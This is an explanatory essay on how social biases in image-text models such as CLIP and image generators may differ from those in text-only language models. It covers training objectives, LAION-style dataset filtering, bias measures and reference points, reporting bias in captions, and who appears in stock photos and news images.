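# Why bias in image-text models may differ from bias in text models

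## How the two kinds of model learn about people, and what counts as bias

Language models learn about people from written text. Image-text models, which match, describe or generate pictures, learn about people from images and the words that accompany them on web pages. Both can acquire social biases, which are systematic differences in how often, or in what way, they depict groups such as women and men. These biases may differ between the two kinds of model because their training data and training tasks differ.

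A text model is a language model trained on text alone. An image-text model is any model trained on pictures together with text.

### Predicting the next word

During training, a text model is given a stretch of text and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (The units are actually tokens, which can be pieces of words.) The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, the model writes by choosing a likely next word, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again.

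Nobody labels anyone's gender in this process, but a model can still learn to associate gender with doctors, or at least with sentences that mention them. Suppose that in the training text, "The doctor took off" is followed by "his" 65% of the time and by "her" 35% of the time. A model that predicts well will give "his" a probability of about 65%.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested this by changing the text. They started from an early snapshot of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data and public snapshots from partway through training. In the next batch of documents, they found those that mentioned professions on which the model showed a gender bias, swapped the stereotypical pronouns for the opposite ones, and trained again. They then gave the model a reading task in which it had to work out which of two workers a "he" or "she" referred to, and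 measured bias as the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it. The gap shrank in both model sizes they tried, for both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. They had not checked that the swapped pronouns referred to the worker, so it was enough for the pronoun and the profession to occur in the same document.

That experiment changes the training data and observes the effect on the model. *How far can bias go?* (2024) only compares the training data with the model's output, but it does so for a finished model, the original OLMo. It finds a strong correlation between the gender split of occupations in the training text and in the output.

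Chatbots learn from more than web text, because developers train them further on example answers and preferences. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not specify. The odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after the first round of further training as in the version trained only on raw text, and 3.1 times as high after the last round. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the data for the first round, which is too little to explain the shift.

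### Three ways to learn from captioned pictures

An image-text model trains on image-text pairs, each made up of a picture and the words found with it. Different kinds of image-text model use these pairs differently.

**Matching models.** The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length, called an embedding. CLIP compares a picture with a caption by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. As Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, explain, training takes a batch of N pairs and considers all N × N ways of combining a picture with a caption. It pushes up the cosine of the N true pairs and pushes down the other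 N² − N. For picture *i*, with similarity s_ij to caption *j*, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where τ sets how sharply the scores separate. The same formula runs the other way, from each caption to all the pictures, and training averages the two. With batches of 32,768 pairs, every step sets 32,768 true pairings against more than a billion false ones.

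Radford and colleagues first tried training the model to predict the exact words of each caption, but they dropped this approach because the model learned too slowly. CLIP therefore doesn't have to produce the word "doctor". It only has to distinguish captions that mention doctors from the others in the batch, and it can use any visible cue that helps, such as a white coat or a stethoscope. If most of the doctors in the data are men, a male face also helps.

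**Text-to-image models** generate a picture from a caption. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a text encoder paired with a denoiser. Training adds random noise to a picture, and the denoiser learns to remove it, guided by the caption's embedding. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise. A caption such as "a doctor in a corridor" doesn't specify the doctor's looks, so the denoiser fills them in based on the pictures it trained on.

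An image generator may use a text encoder that was trained separately. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) describes a generator that encodes captions with T5 or Llama 3.1, language models whose weights stay fixed while the image part trains. Associations from plain text can therefore get into an image generator as well.

Developers usually build chat models that accept images by joining an image encoder to an existing language model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a typical case. The image encoder is SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style matching model, and the language model is Qwen3. A small connector converts image embeddings into a form the language model can process as if they were words. The team first trained only the connector, keeping the encoder and language model frozen. They then trained all three together on about a trillion tokens of mixed material, including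 plain text to preserve the model's language skills.

A chat model of this type carries two sets of biases, one that the language model learned from text and one that the image encoder learned from image-text pairs. In an extreme example, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only a connector with 50 million. GLM-5.2 therefore kept whatever it had learned about doctors from text. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions about images, the system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, while guessing gives about 12%. The questions are not about people, so the result shows only how much the language model can contribute to an answer.

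Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, study cases where that contribution does harm because the statistical patterns learned by the language part outweigh what is in the picture. Suppose a chat model gets a photo of a woman in a white coat and calls her a nurse. We can't tell from that answer alone whether the image encoder placed the photo near "nurse" or the language model supplied the word based on its training text.

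It is unclear how long the two sets will stay separable. According to *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), joining ready-made parts is still the prevailing method, but the field is moving towards training on images and text from the start. Lee and colleagues write that most current models update both parts together, as Qwen3-VL does after its first stage. A model trained on images and text from the start contains no earlier text model to test on its own.

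### Where the image-text pairs come from

OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs for CLIP by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 terms, taking at most 20,000 pairs per term. It did not release them, so LAION, a group that makes open datasets, set out to provide a public substitute. LAION's method became standard.

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built *LAION-400M* from images with alt text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt text is the description a web page attaches to an image for people or programs that cannot see it. The researchers removed duplicates and any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. They then used CLIP to compare each remaining image with its text and dropped pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. *LAION-5B* (2022) uses the same method on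 a larger scale, with thresholds of 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages.

The matching step removes most of the image-text pairs. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), it cut LAION-5B from 50 billion pairs to fewer than 6 billion. DataComp, a later project, keeps the best-scoring 30%. The model that selects the pairs has associations of its own, and these can affect which people remain in the training data for later models.

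Newer datasets follow the same basic method but change the details. *WAON* (Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of the same name, with 155 million Japanese image-text pairs from 2024 and 2025 crawls. The team collected figure captions as well as alt text and used SigLIP 2 for image-text matching. For MONET, Aubin and colleagues cut 2.9 billion raw pairs to 103.8 million. They removed, among others, images that scored low on an automatic measure of visual appeal and 2.4 million images from a list of blocked domains that included stock-photo sites.

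The captions have changed more. Aubin and colleagues had four models write new ones, the Qwen team replaced sparse alt text with model-written descriptions, and *WaiT for the Signal* used Qwen3-VL to caption its data. So the caption on a picture of a person in a 2026 dataset may well come from another model rather than from whoever made the web page. Findings about alt text apply most directly to LAION and the models trained on it.

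### Four terms and one doctor

Take 1,000 pictures whose captions contain the word "doctor". Each shows one person, and 350 of them show a woman. (The numbers are invented.)

*Representation* is how often members of a group appear. For women in this set it is 35%.

*Portrayal* covers the age, pose, framing, clothing and role of the people who appear in the pictures. Perhaps most of the women are in their twenties and smile at the camera, while the men are grey-haired and study X-rays. Replacing 150 of the men with smiling young women would make representation equal but leave portrayal as lopsided as before.

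*Association* is how much more or less often a group occurs with a word than its overall share would predict. Suppose women are 35% of the people who occur with "doctor" and 45% of all the people in the dataset. The second figure is close to what Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* among people whose gender they could label. They measure association as the relative change from the overall share, which is (35 − 45) / 45, or −22%, for women and (65 − 55) / 55, or +18%, for men. If women were also 35% of everyone in the dataset, the association would be zero, even though representation would still be unequal.

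The bias score depends on the formula used. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) uses a measure called Ducher's Z, which divides the gap by the largest gap that the group sizes allow and so runs from −1 to 1. On the doctor pictures it gives −0.22 for women and +0.22 for men. With relative change, the same ten-point gap appears larger for the smaller group, so scores from the two measures are not directly comparable.

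A *reference point* is whatever a measured share is held against. The 35% leads to quite different conclusions depending on it:

| Reference point | Expected share of women | Gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −15 points | Too few women |
| Census figure for working doctors | 35% | 0 | No bias |
| Public opinion: what people guess the share is | 25% | +10 points | More women than people expect |

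The expected shares for the census and for public opinion are also invented, but researchers do disagree, throughout the literature, about which shares to expect. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compare the racial groups in their data with equal shares, about 16% each. Gadhia and colleagues compare their model's characters with the 2025 US labour statistics. Equal shares help test whether a model treats groups alike, and labour statistics help test whether it mirrors the workforce, so calling a percentage "biased" without naming the comparison answers neither question.

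Labour statistics also have problems. Gadhia and colleagues had to match the word "scientist" to a government category that combines life, physical and social science jobs. "Doctor" would be harder to match, because a census counts physicians, while in ordinary text the word also refers to anyone with a PhD. A census also describes only one country, while a web crawl isn't limited to one.

### Perceived gender and race

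All of these numbers depend on someone deciding who is a woman. Photographs rarely come with that information, so researchers use *perceived* gender or race, which is the category a viewer or classifier assigns from appearance and may differ from how the person identifies. The gender labels are usually just male and female, which leaves out non-binary people.

Girrbach and colleagues had three chat models label the people in a sample of pictures, kept mainly the cases where all three agreed, and trained a classifier on those. The classifier could also answer "mixed" or "unclear". Two people then checked 648 images and found none where it had confused men and women. However, it sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden, which could affect how it labels doctors in masks and scrubs.

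Researchers also have to label the gender of characters in stories. Gadhia and colleagues used a language model to do this, and its labels matched the gender given in the prompt 90.5% of the time. Counting pronouns would not have worked, because about 16% of the stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

Race is much harder to classify. In Girrbach and colleagues' check, the two people's agreement with each other scored 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the classifier's agreement with them scored 0.64. The classifier is therefore about as good as a human viewer, but human viewers often disagree. The classifier marked more than half of the people it examined as "unclear". The seven categories also mix race with ethnicity, an inconsistency that Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge but keep so that their results can be compared with earlier work. Errors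 can also be more common for some groups. FairFace, a widely used face classifier, gets race right for 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of others on its own benchmark.

Even for gender, the choice of classifier can matter more than the size of the sample. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran FairFace and another program, DeepFace, on the same faces from LAION-5B. FairFace classified 57 to 61% of the faces as male, while DeepFace classified more than 70% as male. Sampling error was only about half a percentage point. A ten-point disagreement could change the measured share of women among the doctors from 35% to 45% or 25%.

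## What a picture must show and a sentence can leave out

A picture of a doctor gives viewers cues to the doctor's gender, whether or not the photographer meant to, although two classifiers can disagree about whether the doctor is a woman. A sentence about a doctor often leaves gender out. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The doctor administered the test". This difference is the main theoretical reason to expect image-text models and text models to learn different biases.

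The argument has three steps:

1. A sentence can name a role without giving the person's gender, race or age.
2. A photograph of a person usually shows cues to all three.
3. So a model that learns from pictures gets demographic information in cases where a model that learns from text gets none.

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a picture can't convey a fact without also conveying more specific information. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" doesn't specify how big the cup is or how dark the coffee is. A photograph can only convey that fact by also showing, roughly, how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like. You can write that two things differ in size without saying which is larger, but a drawing of the difference has to show which one is.

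Pictures can also leave out information, such as a person's rank. Flickr30K is a dataset of more than 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by crowdworkers. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) discusses a photograph of a bald man with his arms crossed and a blond woman, looking at each other. One crowdworker wrote roughly that, but two others wrote that the woman's boss was scolding or criticising her. The photograph showed gender but not rank, and these two crowdworkers filled in the rank along stereotypical lines. An image-text model therefore tends to get a person's gender from the picture and their role from the words, although visible details such as white coats and stethoscopes can also indicate role.

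### Text gives away more than single sentences suggest

The first step holds for single sentences but less well for whole documents. The sentence after "The doctor administered the test" may well begin with "She". Names also reveal gender, as do words such as "wife" and "brother". The pronoun-swapping experiment on OLMo 2 showed that the clue doesn't have to be close by.

How much a text reveals about a person's gender also depends on the language. A Spanish writer usually has to choose between "el doctor" and "la doctora". *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) points out that Estonian has neither grammatical gender nor gendered pronouns. An Estonian author can therefore write about a doctor for pages without revealing the doctor's gender. English is somewhere between Spanish and Estonian.

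English pronouns can indicate a person's gender but not their race or age. A surname may hint at ethnicity and "retired" may hint at age, but a writer can easily leave out both. The first step is therefore stronger for race and age than for gender, even though most of the research is about gender.

### Some photographs show no clear cue

Guilbeault and colleagues collected pictures from Google Images for thousands of social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and hired 6,392 people to label the faces as female, male or non-binary. Three people labelled each face, and all three agreed on 91% of the images, which supports the second step for gender.

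The researchers also report a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect. By the usual formula, 91% unanimity would give a score above 0.8, so the two figures presumably cover different sets of judgements. The researchers also excluded the 2% of judgements that were "non-binary". They labelled faces, so the 91% does not cover pictures of people with no visible face, such as a surgeon photographed from behind.

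Cues to race are less reliable, as the many "unclear" labels in LAION-400M suggest. Viewers also infer things that a picture can't show. van Miltenburg found that crowdworkers called many dark-skinned people African-American wherever the photograph was taken, and described people they thought looked Asian as Chinese or Japanese. A picture gives a model a person's appearance, and the caption can add a guess about their ethnicity or nationality.

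An image generator can also avoid adding details that the prompt leaves open. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, suggest that it could turn the figure away from the viewer, blur whatever the prompt doesn't mention, or draw a stick figure. A picture of a person therefore doesn't strictly have to show gender. But portraits usually show the face, and a user who asks for a photo of a boss probably wants to see it.

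Another suggestion is to produce a varied set of images. This helps because a single picture of one boss can't represent a group that is 40% female. A text model can write "the boss" without describing the person's appearance, but an image generator that draws a recognisable face has to give it a specific appearance each time, so any balance can only show up over many pictures.

Given these exceptions, the word "none" in the third step is too strong for text, especially in languages like Spanish. But a model that learns from pictures does get cues to gender, and probably to race and age, more often than a model that learns from text.

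### People write down what is unusual

Even the things people do write about appear in text out of proportion to how common they are. Gordon and Van Durme call this gap *reporting bias* in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). In roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. In that text, people "were late" about 15 times as often as they "were on time". The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

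Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why text doesn't reflect how common things are. Writers leave out what readers already know, following the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to be as informative as necessary but no more. Writers also prefer what interests people, so they would mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. There are exceptions, such as brown hair, which people often mention although it is very common, but red hair still gets far more mentions than its share of the population would predict.

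Captions often leave out things that the picture shows. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, compared captions with separate labels of the objects in the same photographs. The most under-reported object appeared in captions only about half as often as in the pictures, although many of the omitted objects were small. People also left out typical properties. They would mention that a scooter was yellow, but not that bananas were.

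Misra and colleagues built this into an image classifier by splitting the chance of a mention into two parts, whether the thing is there and whether it is worth mentioning:

P(mentioned) = P(present) × P(mentioned if present) + P(absent) × P(mentioned if absent)

The network learned from the captions alone to predict separately whether a property was present and whether someone would mention it. It could then give a high probability that the bananas were yellow while predicting that nobody would say so. A classifier that doesn't separate the two treats an unmentioned property as absent.

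For people, the equivalent of "blue pencil" is a *marked* term such as "female surgeon" or "male nurse", where the writer adds a word because the person doesn't fit the expected type. The plain term then suggests the expected type without stating it. *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, 2018) gives "male nurse" as an example of a less common pairing that people over-report. But a marked term doesn't prove that its writer is prejudiced. Van Miltenburg notes that someone who writes "a girls basketball game" may just be giving a detailed description.

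Race in the Flickr30K captions follows this pattern. Van Miltenburg went through all 697 pictures with "baby" in a description and found 504 white, 66 Asian and 36 black babies. At least one description mentioned race for five of the white babies (about 1%), three of the Asian babies (5%) and four of the black babies (11%), so most captions left race out even for black babies. The contrast between the groups is large, but it rests on a dozen pictures, and in some of the Asian cases the crowdworker mentioned the mother's race, not the baby's.

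Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, counted how often words for race came before "woman" and "man" in 20 billion words of online news. "Black" came before 160 in every 10,000 uses of "woman", and "white" before only 48, although white people are the larger group in the United States, where most of the sources were based. Writers also mentioned race more often for women than for men, except that "white" was slightly more common before "man". "Asian", for example, came before 13 in 10,000 uses of "woman" and about 5 in 10,000 uses of "man". Overall, the news mentioned larger racial groups more often than smaller ones, though not in proportion to their size, so rarity alone doesn't explain how often writers mention a race.

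They then tested whether language models had learned this. They inserted words such as "Asian" into ordinary sentences about "a woman", "a man" or "a person" and measured how much less predictable each sentence became. The added word always made the sentence less predictable, but the effect was smaller in sentences about women. This held for race in three older models, including BERT, and for words about sexuality and gender identity in Mistral, Llama and Gemma. MARB also has words for disability, but neither experiment used them.

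### More captions don't solve the problem, but pictures may

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) shows that making a dataset larger doesn't supply some kinds of information that people usually leave out of captions. The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of LAION captions use words like "left of" to describe something visible in the picture. Counts, negations and words about time were also rare. CLIP-style models trained on more data, or with more parameters, did not learn to handle these concepts by default. Captions written by a language model had similar gaps, so replacing alt text with them doesn't automatically add the missing information. Telling annotators explicitly what to include did help.

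Colour is an exception. "Green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", yet image-text models handle the colour of bananas well. They can learn "yellow" from all the other captions that use it, because yellow looks much the same on a banana as on a scooter. But "before" looks completely different in "before a game" and "before an exam".

Perceived gender probably works more like colour. A model can learn what "woman" refers to from millions of captions that use the word, then recognise a woman in a photograph captioned only "doctor". It could then learn to associate doctors with a gender from pictures, even when the captions don't mention gender. This is an inference from Kamath and colleagues' explanation of colour, as they did not test gender.

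### A thousand doctors

An invented example shows how much reporting bias can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 doctors, 600 men and 400 women, and writers mention each doctor once. They state gender for 5% of the men and 30% of the women.

| | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doctors | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Gender stated ("male doctor", "female doctor") | 30 | 120 | 80% |
| Plain "doctor" | 570 | 280 | 33% |

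Women are 40% of the doctors but 80% of the mentions that state gender. There are 400 women and 600 men, so the odds that a doctor is a woman are two to three. Writers state gender six times as often for women as for men, which raises the odds to four to one among the mentions that state it.

A text model that learned these frequencies would assign "female" a 12% probability of appearing before "doctor" and "male" a 3% probability. A researcher who compared the two phrases might conclude that the model associates doctors with women.

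Now suppose each sentence later uses "his" or "her". After the plain word "doctor", the model would predict "his" 67% of the time, and a researcher who tested pronouns would reach the opposite conclusion. Both tests would be accurate, but neither would recover the true 40%. To get that figure, the researcher would have to pool all the pronouns, including those after "female doctor". If the sentences end before any pronoun, the 850 plain mentions give no direct information about gender.

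For the image-text model, suppose someone photographs every doctor once and each photograph clearly shows the doctor's gender. About 40% of the photographs in a representative sample would show women. In the training data of a matching model such as CLIP, the word "doctor" would therefore appear with women about 40% of the time, half as often as the explicit mentions suggest.

The captions still matter. If they use the same wording as the sentences, 120 of the women are in photographs captioned "female doctor". Another 850 photographs are captioned just "doctor", and 33% of those show women. A text-to-image model that reproduced its training data perfectly would draw a woman for 33% of the requests for "a doctor". Women would be under-represented compared with the photographs as a whole, even though the model had added no bias of its own.

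Pictures show the doctors' gender, but the captions affect which prompts elicit it. The example makes pictures look more representative than they are, because real photographers and picture editors don't sample doctors evenly. The reporting rates are also made up, and a smaller difference between them would produce a smaller distortion.

### The plain word "person" leans male

In the example, plain "doctor" leans male partly because writers call some of the women "female doctors" instead. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, found a similar lean in the most general words for people. They used word embeddings, which summarise the contexts in which each word occurs, built from 630 billion words of the May 2017 Common Crawl.

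The researchers compared 30 words for people, such as "person" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 for men. The words for people appeared in contexts more like those of the words for men than those of the words for women. The average difference in cosine similarity was 0.017, which is small in absolute terms but a medium-sized effect relative to the spread between words (d = 0.465). An earlier study found a much larger effect (d = 1.24) for the association of science with men and the arts with women.

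One objection is that "he" may resemble "person" because English writers have traditionally used "he" for a person of unknown gender. Bailey and colleagues raise this problem for earlier studies that counted how often "he" and "she" occur, and argue that comparing contexts is a better test. Their own list of words for men still includes "he" and "man", but the result held up in a range of robustness checks.

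They also looked at words for personality traits. If men are the default, words for men should occur in similar contexts to all sorts of traits, and words for women mainly in similar contexts to stereotypically female ones. As predicted, words for men were about equally close to stereotypically male and stereotypically female traits, while words for women were closer to the female ones. They found the same pattern with a list of 252 verbs.

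This weakens the third step further. When a sentence leaves out gender, a text model can still default to a man, because it has also learned from how words like "person" and "he" are used elsewhere. The embeddings are much simpler than a current language model, so they are better evidence about the text than about how any given chatbot will behave. But the web text that trains language models has this lean toward men, so it would be a mistake to treat gender-neutral text as gender-balanced.

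### Gender-neutral wording in AI-written children's stories

Stories about talking animals show what text models do when they can leave a character's gender unstated. Finkley and colleagues gave six language models the start of a story in which an animal says "I must go to the river" (or farm, kitchen or store) and asked them to continue it. They used seven animals and collected 23,800 stories. A program then identified which pronouns referred to the animal. It scored 0.95 out of 1 on 200 stories that the researchers had labelled by hand.

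In 57.2% of the stories, the animal was "it" or had no pronoun. The animal was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2%, so about 95% of the animals with a gender were male. OLMo 3 left out gender in 85.3% of its stories, but GPT-5.1 did so in only 33.0%. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals male, compared with 40.2% for the older GPT-4o. No model made more than 3.8% of its animals female.

An earlier survey had put almost the same task to 1,327 people, mostly readers of the online magazine *The Pudding*. Finkley and colleagues write that the models were six times less likely than people to produce a female character. However, the people only got the river version, and the models' figure covers all four settings. With the river stories alone, the ratio is closer to five:

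| River stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The models avoided gender more often than people did and chose "he" less often. But their use of "she" fell much further below people's, so a larger share of the gendered animals were male. Counting only the male characters in the river stories would make the models look less biased than people.

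It is unclear why the models do this. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. She calls this a hypothesis because most of the models are proprietary and researchers can only test them from outside. People also used neutral wording in nearly half of their stories, so some of the models' neutral wording may come from how people write about animals.

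The study is relevant to pictures because parents can now use Google's Gemini Storybook to create ten-page illustrated stories. But Finkley and colleagues measured only pronouns and did not test Storybook or any other illustrations, so we can't tell from their results whether a character called "it" in the text would be drawn as male or female.

An illustrator can easily leave an animal's gender open, because most people can't tell a male bear from a female one unless it's wearing a bow or a necktie. In a story about a doctor, the text could still avoid "he" and "she", but the illustrator would have to draw a face, which would probably suggest a gender.

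## Who appears in stock photos, news images and advertising

A picture of a doctor shows a particular person, and on the web that person was often chosen by someone who needed a picture for work. Stock photographers guess what customers will want, picture editors illustrate the day's events, and advertisers look for faces that will help sell something. Web crawlers then collect the pictures and any attached text. If photographers, editors and advertisers choose differently, what an image-text model learns about doctors depends partly on whose pictures it was trained on.

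Researchers have counted women and men in all three sources. They have counted race less often, and class and disability hardly at all.

### Stock photos

Stock libraries such as Getty Images and Shutterstock offer ready-made pictures to marketers, bloggers, newspapers and others. *IA y bancos de imágenes* (Freixa, Redondo-Arolas and colleagues, 2025) links newspapers' growing use of stock photos to cuts in their own photography staff. Stock photos, news images and advertising therefore overlap, and the same photo of a nurse can appear in a news story and in an advert for health insurance.

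Many stock photographers upload their pictures without knowing who will use them. According to *How Getty and Shutterstock are combating algorithmic bias* (Barnett, 2021), those who upload to Shutterstock also write the keywords, so the same person can decide who is in a picture and which words describe it.

In *Investigating representational biases in stock photo website search results*, Song (2021) compared Shutterstock's results for different occupations with US labour statistics and with equal shares, and found some bias in both perceived gender and race. Song also found that photographers used illustrations, silhouettes and close-ups of hands and arms to make pictures fit more topics and audiences, since a picture that suits many customers can sell many times. This helped only a little, because many cues to gender and race remained.

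For *The cost of diversity* (2022), Chichester, Jewell and colleagues searched five image libraries (Adobe Stock, Canva, Getty Images, Microsoft's Office library and Pixabay) in November 2021 for pictures of healthy eating, exercise, quitting smoking, vaccination and pregnancy. They took the first 25 results of each search and kept 495 relevant images.

Only 196 of these pictures were clear enough to classify by race or ethnicity, and 101 of them (51.5%) included someone who appeared to belong to a minority. A group photo counted if even one person in it appeared to, so this figure can make the pictures look more balanced than they were. The split by skin tone was much more uneven. Among pictures of one person, 77.5% showed someone in the lightest of three bands and only 3.6% (nine pictures) showed someone in the darkest. Chichester and colleagues did not compare these shares with a census.

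The odds that a picture included someone from a perceived minority were about two times higher in libraries that charge for at least some of their images than in free ones (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.66). Such pictures made up 68% of those from Getty and 27% of those from Pixabay, which is free. The Pixabay figure is based on 15 pictures, and the comparison by price doesn't adjust for differences in what the libraries offered. Microsoft's library, for instance, had no relevant pictures of people quitting smoking.

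The price gap may affect training data. If free pictures spread to more websites because they cost nothing to use, a web crawl would collect more copies from the less diverse libraries. Removing duplicates, as LAION's builders did, should reduce this effect but may miss cropped or edited copies.

The researchers did the count because they had struggled to find a stock photo of a pregnant Latina woman for another project, according to NC State's *Study Underscores Lack of Diversity in Stock Photography Sites*. In *Representation of skin tone* (2025), a survey of professionals about medical images in genetic counselling, the most common barrier to using diverse images was a lack of diversity in stock photography.

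Chichester and colleagues also provide a rare count related to class. They found signs of wealth, such as expensive French cookware in a kitchen, in 11.5% of the pictures. These signs were less common in the libraries that charge. What counts as a sign of wealth is subjective, as the researchers acknowledge, and only one person classified the full set.

Women appeared in 89.5% of the pictures where the coder could judge gender, and men in 37.6%, with some pictures including both. One of the five searches was for "pregnant woman", which inflates the first figure. Without that search, the study's counts give about 85% for women and 54% for men.

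Women also outnumbered men in searches unrelated to health. *AI, Stock Photography, and Image Banks* (Redondo-Arolas, Codina and colleagues, 2025) covers searches on four platforms for a photograph of "a smiling person" in a landscape, in the city and on the beach. Shutterstock and Getty offer traditional photographs, while Lexica and the AI section of Adobe Stock offer AI-generated pictures. The researchers left out group photos and took the first 50 suitable results for each request on each platform, for a total of 600 images.

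The researchers used equal shares as their reference point because they reasoned that a neutral request should produce a balanced set of people. By that standard, the traditional libraries showed too many women, while the AI platforms came closer to balance. Most of the people shown on both types of platform looked white, although the AI platforms showed slightly more Black people.

Nobody in the 600 images had a visible disability, though many disabilities don't show in a photograph. The images were top search results rather than a random sample, so they are better evidence of what customers see first than of what the libraries contain. Finding none in a random sample of that size would have suggested a true share below about 0.5%.

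A model could learn from a single stock photo library that people on beaches are usually women and that engineers are usually men. We therefore can't infer from the surplus of women in pictures of smiling people whether stock photos of doctors or engineers show too many women.

### Why familiar pictures stay on top

Customers usually see only the first few pages of a stock library's search results, so the ranking matters as much as the collection. Barnett explains that the ranking depends partly on past downloads. If customers have mostly downloaded pictures of white people without disabilities, those pictures come up first for the next customer, who is then more likely to download one of them. Andrea Gagliano, Getty's head of data science, confirmed to Barnett that downloads of stereotypical images influence the results many other users get.

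Customers' preferences add to the effect. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) showed people sets of eight pictures of workers in the same occupation and asked them to choose one for a business presentation. People tended to choose a picture that matched the majority gender in the job, even after the researchers adjusted for how professional, competent or attractive the worker looked. In a job that is 90% one gender, their estimates imply that the odds of someone choosing a picture of that gender are roughly twice the odds for a comparable picture of the other gender.

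In a simplified example of how this could build up, a library's top results for a male-dominated job start out half women and half men. Customers are twice as likely to choose any given photo of a man as one of a woman, and each new ranking exactly follows the previous round's downloads.

| | Women in top results | Women in downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50% | 33% |
| Round 2 | 33% | 20% |
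| Round 3 | 20% | 11% |

After three rounds, only one download in nine is a picture of a woman, although the library itself has not changed. The actual effect is probably weaker, because real rankings also use other information, and Gagliano says that Getty's results change daily and differ by region.

The example also suggests why adding new pictures may not be enough. In 2014 Getty and Sheryl Sandberg's Lean In Foundation launched the Lean In Collection, which aimed to show more women and girls in leadership roles. Project ShowUs followed in 2019, with Dove among the partners, and cast ordinary people instead of models. These collections help customers who look for them, but when other customers search, a new picture with no downloads has to compete with pictures that have been downloaded for years.

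Tristen Norman, Getty's director of creative insights for the Americas, told Barnett that the collections were "bells and whistles" without changes to keywords, hiring and contributors' habits. Arielle Garcia, chief privacy officer of the advertising company UM Worldwide, suggested adding a step to the ranking so that the people in the results reflect society. Julia Muller of the marketing agency Just Global would favour diverse pictures even if performance dropped for a while.

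The collections' effect is unclear. The stock-library studies from 2021 and later still found large gaps in race, skin tone and disability, but none compared the same library before and after a collection came out. A new collection could also change a training dataset more than it changes which pictures customers use, because a crawler that reaches a library's pages can collect pictures that hardly anyone has downloaded.

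### News images

Events largely determine who is in the news, but journalists decide whom to interview and picture editors decide whom to show. If most government ministers are men, even a newspaper that covers them fairly will print more pictures of men than of women. Studies of news images therefore need to separate the imbalance that newsrooms add from the imbalance that already exists in the world.

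The Global Media Monitoring Project is the largest regular count of who appears in the news. Every five years, volunteers around the world classify the people in a single day's news. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) reports the results for 6 May 2025, which cover 30,049 stories and 58,563 people in 94 countries. Women made up 29% of the people on news websites and 26% of those in newspapers, television and radio, up from 17% in 1995. Most of that increase came before 2010.

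These percentages include people whom a story only mentions or quotes, so they don't measure how many women appear in news pictures. The project also reports that 31% of the women in newspaper stories appeared in a photograph, compared with 23% of the men. On news websites, 41% of the women and 34% of the men appeared in a photo, video or other multimedia element.

The 31% is the share of women in newspaper stories who appear in a photograph, not women's share of the people pictured, which can be calculated from the other figures. Of every 100 people in newspaper stories, 26 are women and 74 are men. About 8 of the women and 17 of the men appear in a photograph, so women are about 32% of the people pictured.

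| | Women among people in the stories | Women who are pictured | Men who are pictured | Women among people pictured (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 26% | 31% | 23% | about 32% |
| News websites | 29% | 41% | 34% | about 33% |

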